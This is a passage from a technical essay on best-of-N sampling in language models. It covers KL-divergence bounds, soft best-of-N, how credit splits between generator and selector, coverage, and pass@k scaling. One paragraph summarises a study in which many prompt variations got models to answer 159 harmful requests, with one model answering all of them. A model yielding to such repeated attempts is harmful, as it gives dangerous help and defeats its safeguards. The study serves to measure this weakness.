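The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is at most log Z, with equality only when q = t. Therefore, no distribution whose divergence from p is at most t's can have a higher average score than t. The bound also gives the inequality behind Mroueh's square-root law, with β in the role of λ.

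If q and t have the same divergence from p, then q's divergence from t equals β times the amount by which q's average score falls short of t's. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) use a version of this fact to show that any method whose score is nearly optimal for its budget must produce nearly the tilted distribution.

Tilting a normal distribution of scores raises its mean by βσ² without changing its spread. The KL divergence is β²σ²/2, so the gain is exactly √(2σ²·KL), the maximum under the square-root law. Best-of-N achieves 92% of the maximum gain at the same KL divergence when N = 10, and 96% when N is a million.

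It can do much worse when the scores are uneven. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Working it through for five draws gives:

| | Worst output | Middle output | Best output | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.086 |
| Best of 5 | 24% | 54% | 23% | 0.277 |
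| Tilted, same KL (0.60 nats) | 41% | 18% | 41% | 0.373 |

Best-of-5 achieves only two-thirds of the possible gain. Because it uses only the ranking of the outputs, it uses much of its divergence to move probability from the worst output to the middle one, which is hardly better. The tilted distribution also depends on how much the rewards differ, so most of the probability it moves goes to the best output.

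But it would take at least 11 draws to return the best output 41% of the time, and best-of-11 has an average score of 0.44. If computing time is the constraint, plain best-of-N is still the better choice.

### How close best-of-N comes

Best-of-N is itself a tilted distribution for a different score, log u, where u is the output's quantile. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes that the likelihood ratio of best-of-N, N·u^(N−1), equals e^((N−1)·log u + log N). Best-of-N therefore achieves the highest expected log u possible for its divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, likewise find that best-of-N is essentially equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback on a transformed reward that preserves the ranking.

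Assuming no ties, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* shows that best-of-N and the tilted distribution coincide for the original scores if and only if there is a highest possible score and a single draw's shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. Best-of-N then divides the average shortfall by N.

Best-of-N is also very close to optimal when the goal is a high win rate. When there are no ties, a distribution's win rate against the generator is its average quantile, so tilting by quantile gives the best possible win rate for a KL budget. Best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time, compared with an optimum of 67.6% at the same divergence. For best-of-4, the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and by 26 draws both are 96.3%. Drawing until a candidate lands in the top 10% has almost the same divergence as best-of-26 but wins only 95% of the time, although it takes just 10 draws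 on average. In a three-output example, Beirami and colleagues also found best-of-N close to the optimum and threshold sampling behind it. Such rankings depend on the objective, as Sriraman and Block (2026) also stress in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

Yang and colleagues prove a more general result about average scores, but for a very simple language model that picks each token (a word or piece of a word) independently. The score of a text is the sum of its tokens' scores. They let the text grow longer while holding the KL budget per token fixed at δ, and set N to e^(δ × length). Best-of-N then returns texts whose token frequencies approach those of the tilted distribution. The two methods therefore reach the same average score per token, and the divergence per token between them goes to zero. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with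 Memory* extends this to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones.

The N in these theorems quickly becomes impractically large. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token text needs about 22,000 draws, and a 1,000-token text needs more than 10⁴³. The total divergence may also keep growing with length, as long as it grows more slowly than the length.

The simulations by Yang and colleagues are more relevant to practical values of N. When they randomly generated probabilities and scores for more than 1,000 outputs, the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution never exceeded 0.01 nats for N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Large gaps like the one in the three-output example may therefore be uncommon when there are many possible outputs, though scores on real prompts aren't random.

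### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N approximates the tilted distribution by sampling alone. It picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(βrᵢ), so β = 0 reproduces the generator and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N. As N grows, its output distribution converges to the tilted one.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the tilted distribution's divergence from the soft one shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most sinh²(β/2)/N, where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The tilted distribution in the three-output table has a β of about 3.4, so about 680 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats. With β = 10, the same guarantee takes about 550,000 draws.

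These extra draws give a better score per nat of divergence, but the method loses some score per draw because it sometimes passes over the best candidate. With a perfect selector, it is useful only for limiting divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies it mainly as a protection against flawed scores.

Their upper bound on soft best-of-N's divergence, mentioned earlier, is log(N / (1 + (N−1)·e^(−β))) for scores between 0 and 1. With 16 draws and β = 2, this gives 1.66 nats, compared with log 16 = 2.77. The bound can be far above the actual divergence because it depends only on N, β and the range of the scores. If high-scoring outputs are already common, even a strong tilt changes the distribution very little.

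*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* removes much of this slack and doesn't require scores to have a fixed range. It proves that, for any N, soft best-of-N is never further from the generator than the tilted distribution it approximates. It also estimates soft best-of-N's divergence from the generator using only the selection probabilities w₁, …, w_N of the candidates in a batch. The estimate is the sum of wᵢ·log(N·wᵢ), so four candidates with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.45 nats. Averaged over many batches, the estimate is never below soft best-of-N's true divergence, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

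## Dividing the credit between the proposal distribution and the selector

When best-of-N returns a good answer, the generator and the selector share the credit. To count their shares in bits, we need a third distribution as a starting point. The simplest choice is a uniform baseline, u, which gives every possible output the same probability. With p for the proposal distribution and q for the distribution after selection, every output satisfies

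log( q(x)/u(x) ) = log( q(x)/p(x) ) + log( p(x)/u(x) )

Averaging both sides over the selected outputs gives

KL(q from u) = KL(q from p) + average of log(p/u) under q

The left-hand side is the total shift from random output to selected output. The first term on the right is the selector's share, which is at most log N − (N−1)/N. The second is the generator's share, which N does not limit.

### A 500-token answer

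A token picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 16.6 bits of entropy (the average of −log₂ of an outcome's probability), so 500 random tokens have about 8,305 bits. If a language model has only 2 bits of entropy per token, the same as a choice among four equally likely tokens, its 500-token answers have 1,000 bits, and the model accounts for the other 7,305. Picking the best of a million answers adds at most 18.5 bits, about 0.2% of the 8,305.

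To get 7,305 bits from selection alone, someone would have to pick from about 10²¹⁹⁹ strings of random tokens.

Selection can change the generator's share, because that share is an average over the selected outputs. Suppose a model gives one of two answers 90% of the time, which puts it 0.53 bits away from a coin flip. If the selector prefers the rarer answer, best-of-2 returns that answer 19% of the time. The selector's share is then 0.05 bits, but the generator's share falls to 0.25, so the total drops from 0.53 to 0.30. In the 500-token case, a selector that rewarded unusual wording could lower the total in the same way, while one that mostly ignored how common the wording was would leave the generator's share near 7,305 bits.

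### Counting only the bits that lead to success

Most of those 7,305 bits buy spelling, grammar and relevance. A fluent but wrong proof can have as many of them as a correct one. To count only what helps, let T be the set of successful outputs and compare the chances of landing in it:

log₂( q(T)/u(T) ) = log₂( q(T)/p(T) ) + log₂( p(T)/u(T) )

The selector's term is now at most log₂ N, because selection can multiply the probability of any set by at most N. For a million draws, that is 19.9 bits. The 18.5-bit limit is slightly lower because it applies to the average over the whole distribution.

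The generator's term can be negative even when the model is far from uniform. For example, a model trained on English would probably be worse than a random-letter generator at guessing a password of ten random letters, because too many of its guesses would look like words.

To see how the count changes, suppose a task is so hard that the model succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. Suppose also that another generator writes equally fluent text but knows nothing about the subject, and succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. With an invented figure for random tokens, the account looks like this:

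| Source of the output | Chance of success | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰ | – |
| Fluent generator with no knowledge of the subject | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 6,940 |
| The model | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 20 |
| Best of a million from the model | about 2⁻²⁰ | about 20 |

The selector's contribution looks negligible if the baseline is random tokens, but it is as large as the contribution of the model's subject knowledge if the baseline is a generator that is merely fluent. The final chance of success is still only about one in a million.

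Reaching a good chance of success takes about 2⁴⁰ draws, or 1.1 trillion. With that many, at least one draw succeeds 63% of the time, and a 99% chance takes about 5 trillion. Each bit that the generator gains halves these numbers. A model that succeeded with probability 2⁻³⁰ would need only about a billion draws for the same 63%, and no improvement in the selector could save as much. (The next section covers the success rates that researchers have measured.)

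### The same arithmetic in hiring

Success probabilities like 2⁻⁴⁰ arise easily, for example when forty independent choices must all be right and each has an even chance of being right.

The same arithmetic applies to hiring. Half of all people are above the median in mathematics, and if skills were independent, a quarter would be above the median in both mathematics and writing. Each further requirement of this kind would halve the pool, so finding someone who meets k of them would mean testing about 2ᵏ people. Requiring someone in the top 1/32 of writers is equivalent to five halvings, or 5 bits of selection, and requiring a one-in-a-million biologist takes about 20 bits.

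An employer who could test everyone alive would have about 33 bits of selection. After finding a one-in-a-million biologist, the employer could also require two skills in the top 1/32 and three above the median. Any further requirement would probably leave nobody. The employer also can't find anyone better than the best person alive, just as best-of-N can't return an output that the generator never produces.

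Training time, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of skills, because teaching two unrelated skills takes roughly the sum of the time for each. When enough skills are required, training takes less time than searching, provided that someone knows how to teach them.

Real skills are correlated, so people with many skills are more common than this calculation suggests. But the correlation may only delay the problem. If it comes mostly from general ability, then once an employer has selected for general ability, the remaining skills vary roughly independently within the selected group, and each new requirement again shrinks the pool by a constant factor.

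Training people, which corresponds to changing the proposal distribution, scales much better than selecting them, yet employers rely heavily on selection. One possible reason is that employers need a test to tell whether a training program works, and they can use the same test to select people instead. Selection is cheaper when the job needs only a few bits. When it needs many, it may be best to select for whatever is hardest to teach and train for the rest.

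### Coverage

How much probability must a generator give to good outputs before selection can work? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this by comparing the generator with a target distribution whose outputs are good. They average the likelihood ratio between the two over the target's outputs:

C = average of target(x)/p(x), for x drawn from the target

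A low C means good coverage. If the target always returns one particular correct answer and the generator produces that answer with probability ε, then C = 1/ε.

KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of this ratio, is much less sensitive to rare outputs. The difference is large in the earlier example, where the target returns a one-in-a-billion output 10% of the time:

| Measure of the gap | Value |
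|---|---|
| e^KL | 6 |
| C, the average ratio | 10 million |
| The largest ratio | 100 million |

Only the last figure is close to the 105 million draws needed to match this target. When a target instead keeps the top fraction w of the generator's outputs, every ratio is the same and all three measures equal 1/w.

Huang and colleagues prove that, when the selector is accurate, best-of-N's shortfall from the target shrinks at least as fast as C/N, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. If the largest ratio is finite, the shortfall also has an upper bound proportional to e^(−N/largest ratio), which falls much faster than C/N once N is several times that ratio.

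Coverage matters even with unlimited computing time. For any method that samples outputs and scores them with an imperfect reward model, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the method falls short of the target by at least ¼·√C times the reward model's root-mean-square error. With an error of 0.01, that is 0.025 points for C = 100 and 0.25 for C = 10,000. This is a worst case, but it means good coverage also limits the damage from a selector's mistakes.

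*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that depends on the number of draws, called the coverage profile, which is the probability that an output drawn from the target has a ratio of at least N. The paper proves that with about N draws, best-of-N falls short of the target's success rate by roughly this probability. In the one-in-a-billion example, the profile is 10% for every N up to 100 million and zero after that. If the rare output is the only successful one, even a million draws recover almost none of the target's 10% success rate.

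A small KL divergence does guarantee some coverage, because the coverage profile can't exceed KL/(log N − 1), with KL in nats. For the same example at N = 1,000, the limit is 30% and the true value is 10%. The limit becomes useless for long texts, because a small divergence at every token can add up to a large total. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task at three lengths and found that the KL divergence between the data and the trained model grew in proportion to the length, but the coverage profile didn't depend on length. During training, the KL divergence fell steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted best-of-N's success better than KL divergence did when N was large. A model's total bits, or its loss on next-token prediction, can therefore be a poor guide to how many draws a task will need.

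The KL divergence does give the number of draws needed in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that about e^KL samples are needed under fairly general conditions. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates their more precise result, that e^(KL+t) samples are enough when t is large and the logarithm of the ratio rarely exceeds its average by more than t/2. If the target consists of the generator's own successful outputs in their original proportions, this logarithm is constant. A success probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ then gives a divergence of 40 bits and requires about 2⁴⁰ samples. The one-in-a-billion example doesn't meet the condition, because the logarithm is 18.4 nats a tenth of the time, far above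 its average.

Poor coverage can also increase the number of samples needed for training. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study algorithms that learn from scored samples while a KL penalty holds them near the starting model (*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*). In the worst case, any such algorithm must draw roughly as many samples as the largest ratio between the best penalized distribution and the starting model, unless the penalty is strong enough to reduce that number. This holds even if the algorithm can sample from updated versions of the model. The number of samples that need a score can be much smaller and needn't depend on coverage, so in this setting finding good candidates can take many more samples than learning to judge them. Foster and colleagues call coverage a form of hidden knowledge in the starting model.

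### A different baseline gives different shares

We can choose a starting distribution other than random tokens. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that people tend to leave out solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find them, so their baseline in effect already includes human intelligence. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution "is the entire problem". Getting a taco takes little effort in Berkeley and a great deal in a desert, so any count of the bits has to take the surroundings into account.

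These percentages depend on the baseline, which is a good reason to distrust them. Suppose the baseline is last year's model, and the new model assigns its own answers an average of 0.1 bits per token more log-probability than the old model does. Over 500 tokens the generator's share is 50 bits, and best-of-a-million accounts for up to 27% of the total instead of a quarter of 1%. If the baseline is the new model, the selector gets all the credit.

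Changing the baseline u doesn't change the selector's bits, because KL(q from p) doesn't involve u. It changes the total and the generator's bits by the same amount. A million draws therefore add at most 18.5 bits to this model whatever the baseline, but the generator's 99.75% share of the total applies only when the baseline is random tokens.

Where to draw the line between generator and selector is also partly a choice. Suppose a system draws 1,000 candidates, a spelling filter keeps about 100 of them, and a reward model picks the best one left. If we count the filter as part of the selector, the selector picks one of 1,000 and its limit is 8.5 bits. If we count it as part of the generator instead, the selector picks one of about 100, its limit falls to 5.2 bits, and the generator gets credit for the other 3.3. Either description works if we use it consistently.

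### What the selector has to know

KL divergence doesn't measure how hard it was to make the right choice. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* illustrates this with two puzzles. One asks what number must be added to a given number to reach a given total. The other asks which variables in a logical formula should be true and which false to give the required result. If each puzzle has one solution among 2⁴⁰ possibilities, solving either is worth 40 bits. But subtraction solves the first in one step, while nobody knows a fast method for the second that works for every large formula.

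Best-of-N with a generator that guesses blindly needs about a trillion draws for either puzzle. The number of draws is exponential because the generator guesses blindly, and it is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is for a method that uses its structure.

The omission can make a skilled selector look unimportant. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, only one of which wins, and a generator picks legal moves at random. After a few hundred draws, the winning move is almost certainly among the candidates. A selector that always finds it shifts the distribution by log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, whether it is a grandmaster who worked the move out or a beginner with an answer sheet. All of the skill in the result comes from the selector, yet the shift is smaller than the one from picking the best of 100 essays, even if the person picking judges essays badly.

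This objection is correct, so we should read the selector's bits as a measure of its effect on the output, not of its intelligence. The same is true of the generator's bits, since a stored list of answers gets as many bits as a model that works out the same answers.

Extra knowledge still doesn't raise the limit, because the selector only picks one of N candidates, and that choice carries at most log₂ N bits. In the earlier PIN example, the selector knew all 13.3 bits of the PIN but could use only 6.6 of them on a batch of 100 guesses. Likewise, an expert choosing among ten bad drafts can use very little of what they know. To use more, they would have to supply new proposals by writing or editing. For an agent built from a predictor and an objective, the practical question is therefore how much of the selector's knowledge can be used to generate the proposals.

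### When a single bit decides everything

Suppose half of a generator's plans are excellent and half are disastrous. With ten draws, a selector that can tell them apart raises the chance of an excellent plan from 50% to 99.9%. As in the earlier coin-flip example, selection adds less than one bit, but that may matter more than the thousands of bits that made the plans readable. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a more extreme example, in which a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed.

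Bits don't measure how much benefit selection brings, and many bits can also bring very little. As another comment on *How to measure optimisation power* notes, if half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, the first bit is enough to reach 0.99 and the next hundred bits add at most 0.01.

The objection is therefore right that a small number of bits can have a large effect. It doesn't make selection more powerful in general, because the one-bit case depends on a generator that already produces excellent plans half the time. If only one plan in a trillion were excellent, doubling that rate would give two in a trillion. Similarly, whoever flips the switch chooses between two futures, but other processes must already have narrowed the possibilities to those two.

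Suppose a machine carries out any million-bit instruction, but only for someone who enters the correct 50-bit password. Someone who can write the instruction can turn a little optimization into a lot, because learning the password gives them control over a million bits. A selector choosing among random passwords and instructions would need about 10¹⁵ draws to find the password even once, and the instruction that came with it would still be random. To get a particular instruction as well, it would need about 2^1,000,050 draws.

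It can take little to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, possibly because the predictor was trained on many helpful answers and already produces them with a probability that is small but far from negligible. A modest adjustment can then have a large effect on its behavior.

### Who gets the credit for training

The generator's 7,305 bits came from training, which itself optimizes toward an objective. It can therefore seem unfair to credit the generator and conclude that objectives contribute little. The same reward model may even both train the generator and select among its answers, as in the WebGPT experiments.

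The decomposition can accommodate this with more terms. Let p₀ be the model before reinforcement learning and p the model afterward. Averaging over the selected outputs, the generator's share splits into the average of log(p/p₀), which measures what reinforcement learning added, and the average of log(p₀/u), which measures what came before it. This assigns credit to stages of a process, and the same objective can receive credit at more than one stage. The selector's term is unchanged, because N limits what happens after training, however the model got its bits.

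Another question is whether to count optimization per answer or once for the whole system. *Measuring Optimization Power* raises this question about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The programmers did their optimization once, when they wrote the program, but it had to search again in every game. Similarly, best-of-a-million on a million separate questions can add up to 18.5 million bits in total, though the selection procedure takes a few lines of code.

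*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a single measure for the whole system. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given average score on it. The complexity *given a model* is the length of the shortest such program that can use the model's weights. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task.

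Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work, whose lengths give an upper limit on a task's complexity given a model. Their programs adapted a model by supplying a prompt, a few added weights or some training data. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. Some programs of only 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, were enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pre-trained could also perform strongly, but often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best performance. Further training cut the required length by several orders of magnitude. This supports giving most of the credit to earlier training, though, as before, the count covers the finished program and leaves out the computation used to find it.

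An even smaller adjustment can be enough. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to tune 13 numbers, totaling 26 bytes (208 bits), in a version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 7.6 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%. The paper also cites a starting accuracy of 88% from other researchers, which would make the gain from reinforcement learning much smaller.

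Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer, but all of that information is relevant to the task, whereas a worked solution contains many details that don't matter. In the GSM8K runs, the model made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem in each pass, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. Training can accumulate those bits in the weights for use on new problems, while best-of-N discards its scores after using them to choose one answer.

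The 208 bits describe one change to the model that affects every answer, so they are not comparable with the 18.5 bits from a million draws. Even a very short description can change each answer greatly. The instruction "answer in French", for example, has 16 characters but changes nearly every word of the output.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the ranking of tokens at only 1–4% of positions, mostly where the original model was uncertain how to continue. At those positions, the token chosen by the trained model had ranked second, on average, in the original model. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to work mainly by choosing among tokens that were already likely under the original model, much as a selector chooses among answers.

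Even so, many small choices can add up to a much larger shift than selecting among finished answers can produce. If each changed position added one bit, a 500-token answer would shift by 5 to 20 bits, which selection could roughly match with a few million draws. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning would shift by 100 to 400 bits, and matching even 100 bits by selecting among complete chains would take more than 10³⁰ draws.

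## How many samples language models need in practice

A model that solves a task with probability p needs about 1/p samples to solve it, so the practical value of repeated sampling depends on how small p tends to be. Researchers measure p by giving a model many independent attempts at each problem in a benchmark. Success rates within a single benchmark often range from nearly 100% to well under 1%.

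### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples solves a problem. It is also the success rate of best-of-k when the selector always recognizes a right answer. The earlier cap on likelihood ratios therefore limits pass@k to k times pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt. The same limit applies to coverage, which is pass@k averaged over a benchmark.

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This is too low on average, because the curve 1 − (1−p)^k bends downward and errors in the estimate of p therefore cost more than they gain. The standard estimator instead asks how often a random choice of k samples from the pool would include a correct one:

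pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Any k samples from the pool are k independent samples from the model, so averaging over all such choices gives an unbiased estimate. If one of ten samples is correct, a random five include it half the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, while the obvious formula gives 41%.

A pool with no correct samples is harder to interpret. For a pool of 2,048, the estimate is then zero for every k, but a problem with a success rate of 1 in 700 would produce that result about 5% of the time.

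### Up to ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on five benchmarks: two sets of math word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), formal proofs in the Lean language, competitive programming (CodeContests), and real software bugs from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 samples per problem on the first four and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each sample was a whole session of reading and editing a codebase.

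On SWE-bench Lite, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The table compares this result with two from much weaker models. The bits gained are the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the success rate rose, and the limit for k attempts is log₂ k.

| Model and benchmark | k | Pass@1 | Pass@k | Bits gained | Limit |
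|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% | 7.7 | 13.3 |

The KL divergence between the selected output and a single sample has slightly lower limits of 6.5 bits for 250 samples and 11.8 bits for 10,000.

The gains fall well short of the limits because selection can multiply a success rate by k only while success is rare. If the model already fixes a bug half the time, selection can at most double that rate, which is a gain of one bit.

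The Pythia result probably overstates that model's ability. Many MATH answers are short numbers, and a model with 160 million parameters can guess some of them correctly in 10,000 tries. All eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests with the same number of tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training, but a working program is also much harder to produce by chance than a short number.

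Automatic tests have flaws too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same code, though dropping those problems barely changed the results. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had tests that rejected some correct solutions.

### Why coverage rises so slowly

On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But when Brown and colleagues averaged over a benchmark, coverage usually followed e^(−a·k^(−b)), where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. Once coverage is high, the unsolved share is roughly a·k^(−b), a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential.

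Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of success rates. Suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1−p)^k dp = 1/(k+1)

On a benchmark whose problems have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the expected share still unsolved is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every problem had a success rate of 50%, which gives the same pass@1, only 1 problem in 512 would remain unsolved after 9 attempts. The evenly spread benchmark improves more slowly because its easy problems are solved almost at once, and the problems left after k attempts are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k.

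The exponent therefore depends on how many problems have very low success rates. If the density of success rates near zero is C·p^(b−1), approximating (1−p)^k as e^(−pk) and integrating gives an average failure rate of about C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function (a continuous version of the factorial). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that a power law in k can arise only from such a density. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, or twice as many when b = 1 and 32 times as many when b = 0.2.

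They checked the explanation on two sets of data: the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems, and attempts to get commercial and open-weight models to answer 159 harmful requests by trying many variations of each prompt. The failure rate on each individual problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts. The average failure rates followed power laws, except for Llama 3 8B's. That model answered every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of requests that were very hard to get answered, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

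This also gives a way to forecast with less compute. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculate the average curve from it, instead of extending the curve directly. On simulated data, this cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold. The forecast still depends on the fitted distribution being right at success rates too small to have been observed, and it fails if the model can't solve some problems at all.

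Very low success rates can come from a model's tendencies as well as from missing knowledge. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) reports that repeated sampling was still the predominant way to use extra computing on a problem in September 2026, but that additional samples may cluster around similar solutions and repeat the same mistakes. The samples are still independent, but a model that strongly favors one wrong approach gives the right one very little probability. The paper proposes planning the k attempts together, which makes them depend on one another.

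### With and without a checker

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere in the batch. When a proof checker or a good test suite can find that answer, higher coverage leads to higher performance. Many tasks have no such checker. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common substitutes: voting for the most frequent answer and ranking the answers with a learned model.

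Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and reward models fell far short of a perfect checker. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems and compared coverage, the success rate with a perfect checker, with the success rates of three selection methods: majority voting, picking the answer with the top reward-model score, and a vote weighted by those scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples, which allows up to 6.6 more bits of selection, raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. The largest improvement from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

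Voting levels off because, with enough samples, it almost always returns the model's most common answer, and more samples don't change the result. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. Ten samples include the right answer 97% of the time, but a vote over many samples almost always returns the common wrong one. Since that answer started with a 40% chance, voting can shift the distribution by at most log₂(1/0.4), or 1.3 bits, however many votes there are. If the right answer were the one with a 40% chance, voting would add the same 1.3 bits and succeed almost every time.

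Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the distance between rising coverage and stalled selection the identifiability gap. They argue that the bottleneck is recognizing right answers rather than generating them, and that past a certain point more samples only make a system surer of a mistake. They express that point as an "effective number of samples", a familiar idea in survey statistics, where n answers with correlation ρ are worth only n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred answers count as about nine, and the count can't exceed ten however many answers are added.

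The reward model had more information than a vote because its input included the reasoning behind each answer. Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems by hand and found that more than 90% of it was valid, so most of these answers were not lucky guesses. A better selector could in principle have distinguished them from wrong answers.

An imperfect checker also limits how accurate selection can be. If it approves every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, the odds that an approved answer is right are 1/f times the odds for a single sample. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 samples and the checker approves 1% of wrong answers. An approved answer is then right only 9% of the time. More samples make it likelier that the checker approves something, but don't improve that 9%. The checker therefore has to be much more accurate for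 hard problems, where right answers are rare, than for easy ones.

### Choosing N from logged data

Without a reliable checker, someone still has to decide how many samples to draw. The reward model's scores can't be used to choose N, because the winning score keeps rising with N even after true quality has started to fall (the next section explains why). Having people rate best-of-N outputs at every candidate value of N would be slow and expensive.

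*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed using records that companies often already have to evaluate best-of-N. In these records, the model gave one answer per prompt and a user rated it. The method uses the earlier result that best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its rank. To find the rank of a logged answer, the researchers draw fresh answers to the same prompt and count how many score lower. Nobody needs to rate the fresh answers, and the same batch works for every N.

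The quality of best-of-N can be estimated by multiplying each logged rating by its factor and averaging the results. This estimate is noisy, so the researchers first predict the ratings of the answers that best-of-N would choose, then use the weighted logged ratings to correct the predictions. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor.

The method was tested on GSM8K with three small models and two reward models, OASST-RM-2.1 and the more accurate Skywork-Reward-V2. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single sample to best-of-256.

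| Model | With OASST | With Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

All six combinations have the same limit of 6.6 bits, so the differences between them come entirely from the models and the selectors. With OASST, Qwen3.5-4B did better with a single sample than with any larger N tested.

Schweisthal and colleagues compared two rules for choosing N. The first picks the N with the highest estimated quality. The second picks the N whose improvement over a single sample has the highest lower confidence limit, and stays with a single sample if no limit is above zero. For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, the first rule made accuracy worse in 73% of trials and the second in 14%. The second rule is more cautious, so it gains less when the selector is good. For Gemma-2-2B with Skywork, it gained 20.6 points, compared with 22.9 for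 the first rule.

Large values of N are hard to evaluate from logged ratings. Best-of-256 almost always returns an answer from the top few percent, so the estimate depends mostly on the few logged answers that rank that high. The researchers calculated that 3,973 logged ratings had an effective sample size of only about 25 for estimating the quality of best-of-256. When they allowed N up to 512, the cautious rule's failure rate for Qwen3.5-4B with OASST rose from 14% to 33%.

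### What a better generator is worth in samples

Two models can be compared by how many samples the weaker one needs to match the stronger one. If a weak model solves a problem 1% of the time and a strong one 50% of the time, 69 samples from the weak model match one from the strong model, provided that a checker can find the right answer. The strong model's advantage is then equivalent to about 6 bits of selection, since log₂ 69 ≈ 6.1.

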